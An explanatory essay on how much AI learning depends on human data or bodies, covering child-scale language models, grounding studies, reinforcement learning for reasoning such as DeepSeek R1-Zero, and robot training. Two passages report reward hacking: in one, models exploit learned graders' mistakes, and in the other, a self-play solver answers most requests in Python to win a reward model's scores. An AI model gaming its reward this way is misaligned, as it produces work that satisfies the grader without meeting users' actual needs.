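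Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, trained models under conditions closer to a child's. They recorded eight American children at home for most of their first 1,000 days, and trained a separate model on the 6 to 27 million words that each child heard. Each model received sound, with no marks to show where words begin. It went through each day once, in order, and at the end of the day replayed some speech from earlier days, to imitate how sleep is thought to strengthen memories. It learned units resembling English speech sounds, then thousands of words, at about the same pace as the child. Models without the replay had trouble learning words even from plentiful speech, according to Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), in the Russian science magazine *N + 1*. This partly supports the organisers' defence of repetition.

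The experiment tested sounds and words but not grammar. The researchers also replaced the noisy recordings with clean speech synthesized from transcripts, which removed a difficulty that children have to overcome.

Children also get responses from other people, and BabyLM tested a version of this in 2025 with a track that let a large language model correct or score what a small model wrote. Charpentier and colleagues found that this was less effective than training on ordinary text. The result gives no sign that correction is what small models lack, though the track did not test feedback alone, since the large model had itself learned from a vast amount of text.

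### Taking the deciding sentences out

Chomsky's critics argue that other sentences supply enough indirect evidence for learning a construction. If they are right, a model should learn the construction even from text that contains no examples of it. Misra and Mahowald tested this in 2024 with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. Models trained on text without these phrases still preferred them to scrambled versions, apparently with help from more common phrases such as "a few days".

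Yang, Bisazza and colleagues tried the same with Chomsky's cases. They assembled text resembling what children hear, about three-quarters of it transcribed speech, and removed the sentences that would directly settle the rule for questions or for reflexive words such as "herself". They also tested "wanna" and island constraints, which rule out questions like "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs that a transformer, the standard kind of language model, judged correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

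| Construction | 10 million words, filtered | 50 million, filtered | 50 million, unfiltered | 100 million, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 |

All the scores from filtered text are reliably above chance, and the researchers take them as evidence against the claim that innate syntax is the only route to these rules. For questions and "wanna", the scores are weaker evidence than that suggests, because a model can evidently get many of these pairs right from nearby words alone. The researchers also trained a crude model that uses only the previous four words and cannot represent sentence structure. Trained on the filtered 10 million words, it scored 60.7% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77.4% on "wanna", about the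 same as the transformer.

Reflexives and islands are better evidence. Trained on 50 million filtered words, the transformer scored 65.1% on reflexives, compared with 43.1% for the crude model, and 72.2% on islands, compared with 61.4%. In both cases the transformer had learned something about structure from indirect evidence, though less than children learn from a similar amount.

Chomsky's own example, the structural rule for forming questions, has held up best. The transformers barely learned it from any amount of child-like text, and restoring the sentences that distinguish it from other rules did not help. In an earlier experiment by Yedetore and colleagues, networks trained on family conversations did not adopt the rule either.

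These failures do not show that children have innate grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues gave their models some biases like those theorists have proposed. They trained one model on nested brackets before English, and steered another towards the grammatical structure of each sentence. Both did better on general grammar tests, but neither improved consistently on the four constructions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that current models neither disprove Chomsky's argument nor show that innate grammar is necessary. The claim that children encounter too few words to learn grammar without language-specific biases has therefore not been disproved.

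### Languages no human could learn

Chomsky has also argued that we can learn nothing about people from language models, because the models would learn impossible languages just as easily. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training copies of GPT-2 on altered English text. In one version, a program shuffled the words of each sentence at random. In others, it applied a fixed shuffle, reversed part of the sentence, or placed the marker for singular or plural four words after the verb, so that the model had to count words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions.

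Bowers (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, replies that the models learned several of the impossible languages easily, and that the hardest was the random shuffle. This objection is serious because random shuffling destroys information about which word comes next, so any learner would do worse, whatever its preferences. The linguist Tim Hunter separately objected in 2025 that the study never compared a counting rule with a rule based on phrases, which is the contrast that matters to linguists. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the tests to 12 languages and found that GPT-2 mostly separated real languages from impossible ones.

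If Bowers is right, language models are poor models of children. That would also strengthen the case against the in-principle claim, because a learner with no human-like preference for possible languages would still have learned English.

### The structure of colour and space

The claim about meaning is harder to test than the one about grammar, because people disagree about what would count as a model having learned meaning. Researchers have mostly tested something narrower, whether a model's internal description of a subject has the same structure as the subject. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested this for colour. They compared how far apart colours look to people, on a standard scale, with how far apart the colour words are inside several text-trained models. Orange, for example, should be nearer to red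 than to blue in both. The two sets of distances matched better than chance, and the match was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

Matching distances do not establish which colour each word refers to. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked how much extra information a model needs to connect words to what they refer to. Their prompts contained small grids typed out in characters, each labelled with a word such as "left" for the position of a marked square. They then tested the model on related words the examples had not included, such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the numerical codes computers use for colours.

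Small models learned little from the examples. The largest, a version of GPT-3, learned the words it was shown and extended the pattern to several others. A few dozen examples were enough only because the model had already learned from text how the words relate to each other. The grids and codes were also text, so the model never perceived a direction or a colour. Still, the study suggests that connecting words to perception may need far less data than learning the words did.

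### What a probe can show

Researchers often look for knowledge inside a network with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the network's internal values on many inputs. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the values contain information about the property.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) used probes on a network called Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The researchers trained the network to predict the next move using lists of moves from about 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Nearly all the moves it predicted were legal, even when the researchers left a quarter of the possible openings out of its training, so it had not simply memorised games.

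A probe then predicted from the network's internal values whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained network. The comparison is necessary because a probe may learn to compute the answer itself.

A probe can accurately read information that the network contains but does not use. To test whether the network used its record of the board, Li and colleagues changed the internal values so that the probe would read a different disc on one square. The network's predictions changed to match the legal moves on the altered board, with an average of about 0.1 errors per position, compared with 2.7 when they left the values alone. This showed that the network was using that record to choose moves.

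A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information. Li and colleagues got poor results with linear probes. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that the information was there in another form, and that linear probes work well if they look for "mine" and "the opponent's" instead of black and white.

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that predicting symbols can never produce a model of what the symbols describe. It is weaker evidence about language, because a list of Othello moves determines the board exactly, while ordinary text leaves out most of what its writers could see.

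### Where text leaves gaps

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues measured some of what text leaves out. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models. The scales included how pleasant the thing a word names is, how much one experiences it by smell, and how much one acts on it with the hands or feet. The models' ratings closely resembled people's on the abstract scales, less so on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement.

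Models also trained on pictures matched people's ratings more closely on the vision-related scales. This suggests that pictures supply something text lacks, although these models were also newer and differed in other ways. The ratings are judgements about experience, so a low match does not show that a model would fail at a practical task involving smell or movement.

Blind children learn to speak without pictures, and pictures have not yet helped small models with language. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that no entry in that year's track for text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. Charpentier and colleagues think the way they supplied the images may have held competitors back.

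### The object on the table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun gave an example of something he believed models could not learn from text. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down, and that not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it.

Text-trained models already had much of this knowledge. PIQA tests everyday physical sense with two-choice questions, such as how to separate an egg yolk using a bottle. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, trained only on text, scored 82.8%, compared with about 95% for people, though it warned that some of the questions might have been in the training text. Later models answered LeCun's own question correctly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 answered such questions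 easily a year after the interview. GPT-4 also trained on pictures, but the text-only GPT-3.5 could answer LeCun's question too. Nearly all of both models' training text dated from before October 2021, so they are unlikely to have learned the answer from discussion of the interview.

LeCun was wrong to infer that a model could not learn this fact, though he may have been right that hardly anyone writes it down. People write about plates sliding on trays and drinks spilling when someone bumps a table, and a model can find the general pattern in such cases.

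When LeCun returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, he maintained that language models do not really understand the physical world. He estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes per second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. The text used to train a large model comes to about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world.

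The comparison shows that children receive a lot of data that models do not, but it does not show that children need that data. What a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so most of the visual data adds little. Blind children receive no visual data and still learn, through touch and from what people tell them, that things on a table move when the table moves.

LeCun's claim about efficiency has better support. The ten leading BabyLM entries trained on 10 million words of text scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical reasoning where guessing would score 37.5%. Children who have heard that many words know what happens to a cup on a table when someone moves the table. Text can teach such facts, but present methods need enormous amounts of it. Whether a model that answers correctly also understands is a separate question, and more correct answers will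 not settle it if understanding means something more than answering correctly.

### Grounding at second hand

A defender of embodiment can accept all these results and reply that people with bodies wrote the text. Its colour words reflect how humans see colour, and its stories about spilled drinks come from people who have spilled them. On this view, language models still relied on human perception, which they got second-hand from the text.

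The reply is correct about the data, and it fits the results. Models do well on subjects that people describe often and in detail, and worse on smell and movement, which people find hard to put into words. But the reply changes the original claim. Bender and Koller's octopus also had second-hand information, because it was listening to people who could see their islands, and it was still supposed to fail when someone needed practical advice. The results refute the claim that a system must have its own senses to give such advice, but they leave open whether somebody must have perceived the world first, which no experiment with human writing could test.

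Text can give a model second-hand knowledge of the physical world only where people have described it. A person can explain in a sentence that a cup moves with the table, but nobody writes down the changing pressure of each finger while lifting the cup, so a robot has to learn that skill from something other than text.

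## Experiments without human solutions or step-by-step grading in reasoning

Published solutions to mathematics problems usually leave out the false starts and checks that led to them, so a model that imitates them gets few examples of how to notice a mistake and recover. Researchers still relied heavily on human solutions to teach language models to reason, and some found that correct reasoning also seemed to require grading every step.

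### Grading answers or grading steps

Outcome supervision grades only the final answer, while process supervision grades each step of the reasoning. A program with an answer key can grade final answers, but grading steps usually requires a person who can follow the argument. Process supervision therefore costs far more, but it catches solutions that reach the right answer through mistakes that cancel out.

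Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school word problems. They trained one model to imitate human solutions, which they counted as process supervision. They gave another only five worked examples in its prompt, then trained it on its own solutions that reached the right answer. The first model got 22.3% of final answers wrong and the second 23.5%, so thousands of human solutions made little difference to the answers. They made more difference to the reasoning, since 11.4% of the first model's solutions with a correct final answer still contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's.

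Uesato and colleagues concluded that getting the steps right required feedback on the steps or a learned grader that could substitute for it. They trained a grader only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer, yet its scores agreed better with people's judgements of the individual steps than with the answer labels it had trained on. RL with this grader as the reward cut the share of flawed solutions to 5.5%, compared with 3.8% for the best system trained with step grades. These percentages are rough because the human raters often disagreed. The figure of 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if only one did.

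*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, used harder competition problems and many more labels. People graded 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict their grades. It scored each solution by multiplying together its estimated probabilities that each step was right. The solutions it picked from many candidates for each problem were correct 78.2% of the time. On 234 recent exam questions, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote and 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes, which had about ten times as much training data.

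This is good evidence that step labels produce better graders. But Lightman and colleagues did not use either grader to train the model that wrote the solutions, deliberately leaving that for later. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model needs graded steps to learn to reason. Neither paper claimed that learning from answers alone was impossible.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

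In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason with neither human solutions nor graded steps after pretraining. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published the method in *Nature* that September. DeepSeek began with a base model that had read 14.8 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. It then repeated this loop 10,400 times:

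1. Take 32 questions with known answers or tests, such as competition problems, programming tasks and logic puzzles. A short template asks the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer.
2. Have the model write 16 separate answers to each question.
3. Check each answer automatically. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a further reward for following the template.
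4. Compare each answer with the others to the same question. If answer *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

The advantage of answer *i*, which has reward *r*ᵢ, is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards). Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. Two restraints keep the model from changing too much at once.

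Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, so the update puts more weight on rare successes. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

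The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the most common of 16 answers to each problem was used. The average human competitor scored much lower. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It was shown no examples of this during RL, but longer and more careful answers were right more often, so the updates made such answers more likely.

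DeepSeek also chose not to use a learned grader for reasoning, either for answers or for steps, because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders' mistakes during long training runs. Process supervision was supposed to make reasoning more reliable, but using a learned grader to provide it would have made the reward easier to exploit.

People still wrote many of the questions and most of the answer keys. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that the mathematics questions excluded proofs because a program could not easily check them. AIME is graded only on final answers, so its scores are not evidence for or against Uesato and colleagues' finding about flawed steps.

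### Why DeepSeek added human examples anyway

R1-Zero was hard to read, switched between English and Chinese in the middle of an argument, and was weak at tasks such as writing. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore collected several thousand examples of readable reasoning. R1-Zero produced the raw solutions. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the reason for collecting these examples as "primarily product-driven".

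Training on the examples made the model better at following instructions and worse at mathematics. Its score on a test of following instructions was 71.7%, up from R1-Zero's 46.6%, but its AIME score was 59.0%, down from 77.9%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. Further RL recovered most of the loss, and the finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which people preferred although it slightly lowered performance. As with the cars that learned to drive by self-play, the human examples mainly helped the system behave in ways that suit people.

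### Models that write their own problems

Training R1-Zero still required a supply of questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained model writes small programs and sets itself three kinds of task: predict what a program will output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code shows whether a task is valid and whether the answer is right, so the system needs no human questions or answer keys at this stage.

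Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried the same idea on ordinary instructions. One model plays two roles, a challenger that writes requests and a solver that responds to them. The solver's reward is the score of its response, and the challenger's reward rises as that score falls. The trained model won 40.6% of comparisons with the original, compared with 40.9% for a model trained by RL on an existing collection of requests. Ties were counted separately, so an unimproved model would have won about a third.

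Calling this experiment "data-free" is an overstatement, because the starting model had already learned to follow instructions and the scores came from a separate reward model trained to judge responses. In some runs the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, regardless of their content, because one reward model gave such answers high scores. Kuba and colleagues reduced the problem by also having the starting model rate the quality of each exchange.

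Newer systems often bring back some outside material. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero, in which one copy of a model writes mathematics questions for another, stops improving after a few rounds. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes R-Few, which uses labelled examples to guide the questions, and SPICE, which bases its questions on documents. The system in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) starts from a fixed collection of formal problems. For each one it has not solved, it writes a related but easier problem, and a program checks every attempted proof. In Go, an improving opponent automatically supplies harder games, but a model that writes its own problems has to keep finding new ones that are solvable but not too easy. Human material still seems to help with that.

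### Generated proofs in AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program can check every step. This makes it possible to reward correct reasoning as well as correct answers without a human grader. But formal proofs take so much effort to write that few were available for training, so DeepMind generated more.

To train AlphaGeometry, described in *Nature* in January 2024, DeepMind used a program that drew random geometric figures and a built-in symbolic deduction engine that worked out what followed from them. The program then traced each conclusion back to the parts of the figure it depended on. Some proofs needed a point that the conclusion did not mention, and these taught a language model to add helpful points, which is often the creative step in olympiad geometry. DeepMind trained the model from scratch on about 100 million generated examples,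 without human proofs or ordinary human text. Together with the deduction engine, the model solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for branches of mathematics other than geometry, works in the proof-checking language Lean. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. Even a bad translation was useful, because it gave AlphaProof a definite statement to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. Before practicing on the translated statements, AlphaProof had trained on code, mathematical text and about 300,000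 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean, so the practice added to the human proofs rather than replacing them.

### Mathematics in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The same month, an internal Claude model found a faster algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT, which overturned a central assumption of theoretical computer science. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that the model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

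These problems had no human solutions for the models to imitate, so a model can solve a problem without having seen it solved. It is less clear which training signals made this possible, because OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much less about how they trained these models than DeepSeek did about R1-Zero. RL on checkable problems probably contributed, and better pretraining may have too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluation organisation METR used figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 to calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

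### What a base model can do in 256 attempts

R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems per attempt before RL, so RL may mainly have made it do reliably what it could already do occasionally, rather than taught it to reason.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

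1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raises that success rate from 1% to 50%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but the base model could already solve the problem given enough attempts.

Models trained by RL did better than their base models when given one attempt at each problem. With tens to hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the programming results, because a guessed program would rarely pass every test.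 For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one sound argument for five of the six problems they could judge.

Imitation, by contrast, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to "current" RL methods and left open whether much larger training runs would change it.

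Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the improvement to a small share of tokens. On 120 AIME problems, a small base model scored 10.0% and its RL-trained version 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised the score to 18.4%, about nine-tenths of the gain from RL. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, produced about a third of the gain. But inserting words like "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the substitutions later in the solution. So RL had taught the model when to make certain choices, and the base model supplied nearly everything else.

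### Rewards from coin tosses

If RL mostly draws out existing abilities, the reward may not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on 500 competition problems. These are the gains in percentage points:

| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
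| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from somewhere else. Shao and colleagues traced part of it to the model's habit of reasoning by writing Python code without running it. Before RL, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training with the false rewards raised the habit's frequency from 65% to over 90%.

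The update rule can explain how random rewards strengthen a habit. Random rewards raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it, so their effects should cancel. But the rule also limits how much a probability can change in one update, for example to 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 0.1 then cannot rise above 0.12, while a token at 0.9 never reaches its upper limit of 1.08, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argue that this uneven limit favours whatever the model already tends to do.

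The effect of false rewards depends heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, false rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports an explanation for the large gains on the older test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, so it had evidently seen many of them before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that false rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. Researchers have not settled how much of the effect is due to recall, the update rule or the general strength of the model.

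A better score after RL does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward. A convincing experiment needs new problems, several model families and a comparison with a random reward.

### What longer and more selective training adds

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied to the sceptics by running RL for much longer. They report reasoning strategies that the base model could not reach "even under extensive sampling". But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* acknowledges that after thousands of steps, ProRL's gains shrank and performance sometimes declined.

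The type of problem also affects the result. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that RL widened the range of logic puzzles its models could solve. Such puzzles are probably rarer than mathematics in pretraining text, so RL would have more to add. On AIME math problems, the smaller base model overtook its RL-trained version given enough attempts, but the larger one never did.

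Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that many-attempt scores fall partly because the model keeps training on problems it can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely improve the many-attempt score, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised the single-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

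The researchers also tracked individual problems during ordinary RL. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but later in training even more problems became unsolvable. When the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. A model trained with DeepSeek's update would learn nothing from such problems, but a rule that directly penalises each wrong answer can still steer the model away from its usual mistakes.

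This is the best evidence that RL can add something, but failing 256 times does not show that a model was unable to solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a small number of demonstrations to get models past problems they were learning nothing from. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on solutions from a teacher model, and then continued with RL. On average, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary RL left it 0.5 points below. Like the human videos used to train OpenAI's Minecraft agent, the demonstrations showed the models how to do things they would rarely discover by trial and error.

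Studies of the models' internal workings disagree in a similar way. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 reasoning-related features that were absent early in RL but present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed which answers a model gave without changing how it internally represented arithmetic errors. Both findings could be right because the studies measured different things.

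The dispute is partly about where to draw the line between a new ability and a more reliable one. Suppose an argument takes 100 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the argument about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises the figure for each step to 99.9%, the model will succeed about nine times in ten. We could say that RL only made the model more reliable, since the base model could already take every step. But finding the argument with the base model would require tens of thousands of attempts and a way to recognise a correct one. Yue and colleagues themselves point out that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. RL can therefore make it practical to find solutions that the base model could reach only in principle, even if it adds no new steps.

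### Human reasoning in the pretraining text

If much of R1-Zero's ability was already in the base model, it came from the pretraining text. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text included so much mathematics and code that the base model had seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data", which let it produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add these deliberately, but they indirectly exposed R1-Zero to the output of models trained on human demonstrations.

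R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can learn to reason well without a purpose-built collection of human solutions or graded steps, but it still had an indirect signal from the human reasoning in its pretraining text. Briakou and colleagues estimated how much an indirect signal had helped PaLM to translate by removing it and training again. The same experiment for reasoning would involve removing worked solutions, proofs and explained code from the pretraining text and repeating DeepSeek's RL. DeepSeek did not do this, and it would be difficult because people explain their reasoning in almost every kind of writing.

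AlphaGeometry is the clearest case, because its language model was trained without human text. It shows that a network can learn to find difficult proofs from generated examples alone, at least in one branch of mathematics where people can write down the rules of deduction. The approach does not extend easily to problems stated in ordinary language, because a model trained without human writing could not interpret the question.

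## How much real-world interaction robots have needed

The argument that AI needs a body is strongest in robotics, because a robot, unlike a system that finds proofs, has to move real objects. The debate in robotics is now largely about how many hours of physical experience a robot needs and whether that experience has to be its own.

### Two claims about bodies

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) gave the argument its best-known form in AI. Its "physical grounding hypothesis" holds that an intelligent system must have its representations "grounded in the physical world", so it needs sensors and motors and must "extract all its knowledge from physical sensors" rather than from typed input. Brooks argued partly from evolution, noting that life took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, while people have had writing for only about 5,000 years. He concluded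 that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can move around and react to its surroundings.

Brooks accepted that evidence could prove him wrong. In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni replied that robotics was neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. He proposed that AI systems could instead act inside operating systems and databases, roughly as today's coding agents do.

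Psychologists had already tested a related claim on animals. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. When the kittens were then tested on a surface with an apparent drop on one side, those that had walked could tell the deep side from the shallow one, but those that had been pulled showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals must move themselves to develop normal visual skills.

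Other researchers had trouble replicating this result. In 1988 Richard Walk and colleagues gave some of the passengers toy racing cars to watch, and those kittens did learn to tell the two sides apart. The original passengers may have paid too little attention. Since Walk's kittens could still move their heads, his experiment doesn't show that a completely passive animal would learn.

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), Benjamin Spiegel argues that combining models of text, pictures and actions will not produce human-level general intelligence in the near term. He thinks problems such as untying a knot or repairing a car require physical understanding that symbols cannot fully represent, and that researchers should treat interaction with the environment as primary.

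Brooks and Spiegel both combine a claim about intelligence in general with a claim about physical skill. The general claim has fared badly, because the systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 had no bodies, although they learned from text written by people who did. Spiegel can avoid this objection because he counts car repair as part of general intelligence, but then his general claim depends on his claim about physical skill. Brooks was closer to right about which abilities are hard, since AI systems were solving olympiad problems before robots could reliably pick up a wine glass.

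### Walking learned in simulation

A simulated robot can fall over millions of times without damage, and thousands of copies can practise at once, much like the cars in Gigaflow. Developers reward the robot for moving as instructed without falling. They also vary details such as ground friction so that the robot doesn't rely on one exact setting. They then copy the trained network to a real robot.

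In 2019 Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues at ETH Zurich used only simulated practice to teach a four-legged robot called ANYmal to walk. Their simulator could not predict how the robot's motors would respond to commands, so they recorded the real motors for less than four minutes and trained a small network to imitate them. In 2022 Takahiro Miki and colleagues took an ANYmal with a newer simulation-trained controller on an hour-long hike in the Alps, and it kept to the time recommended for human hikers.

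These results refute the claim that a robot must practise in the real world before it can walk. People supplied the simulator's physics and the motor recordings, but neither contained examples of how to walk. The robot did still learn by acting with a simulated body, as a defender of embodiment could fairly point out. But that kind of learning isn't strictly necessary either, since Genghis, a six-legged robot that Brooks described in 1990, crossed rough ground without training, using simple rules that people had written.

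### Learning from video before moving an arm

Manipulation (handling objects) has been harder to learn without real data. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to get most of the knowledge a robot needs from video. They trained a network on more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, to predict the features of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze that network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm steered by people. The second network predicts the features of the next camera image from those of the current image, the arm's position and a possible action.

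To use the system, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, which has features *g*. The system tries hundreds of possible actions in its own predictions and looks for the one that minimises

‖*P*(*a*; *s*, *z*) − *g*‖,

the difference between the predicted features and the desired ones. The arm makes that movement, the camera takes another picture, and the system plans again. Planning each action took 16 seconds.

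Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that did not appear in the robot recordings, using the same model of arm. They compared it with Octo, which imitates demonstrations and had trained on more than a million robot recordings. The table shows average success rates from ten trials per task in each lab.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
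| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These figures are rough. The system grasped a box in only 25% of trials when grasping was the whole task, but picked up and placed one in 65%, so the scores must depend heavily on the details of each test. People also helped by supplying photographs of the intermediate stages of the pick-and-place task and by trying several camera positions until one worked.

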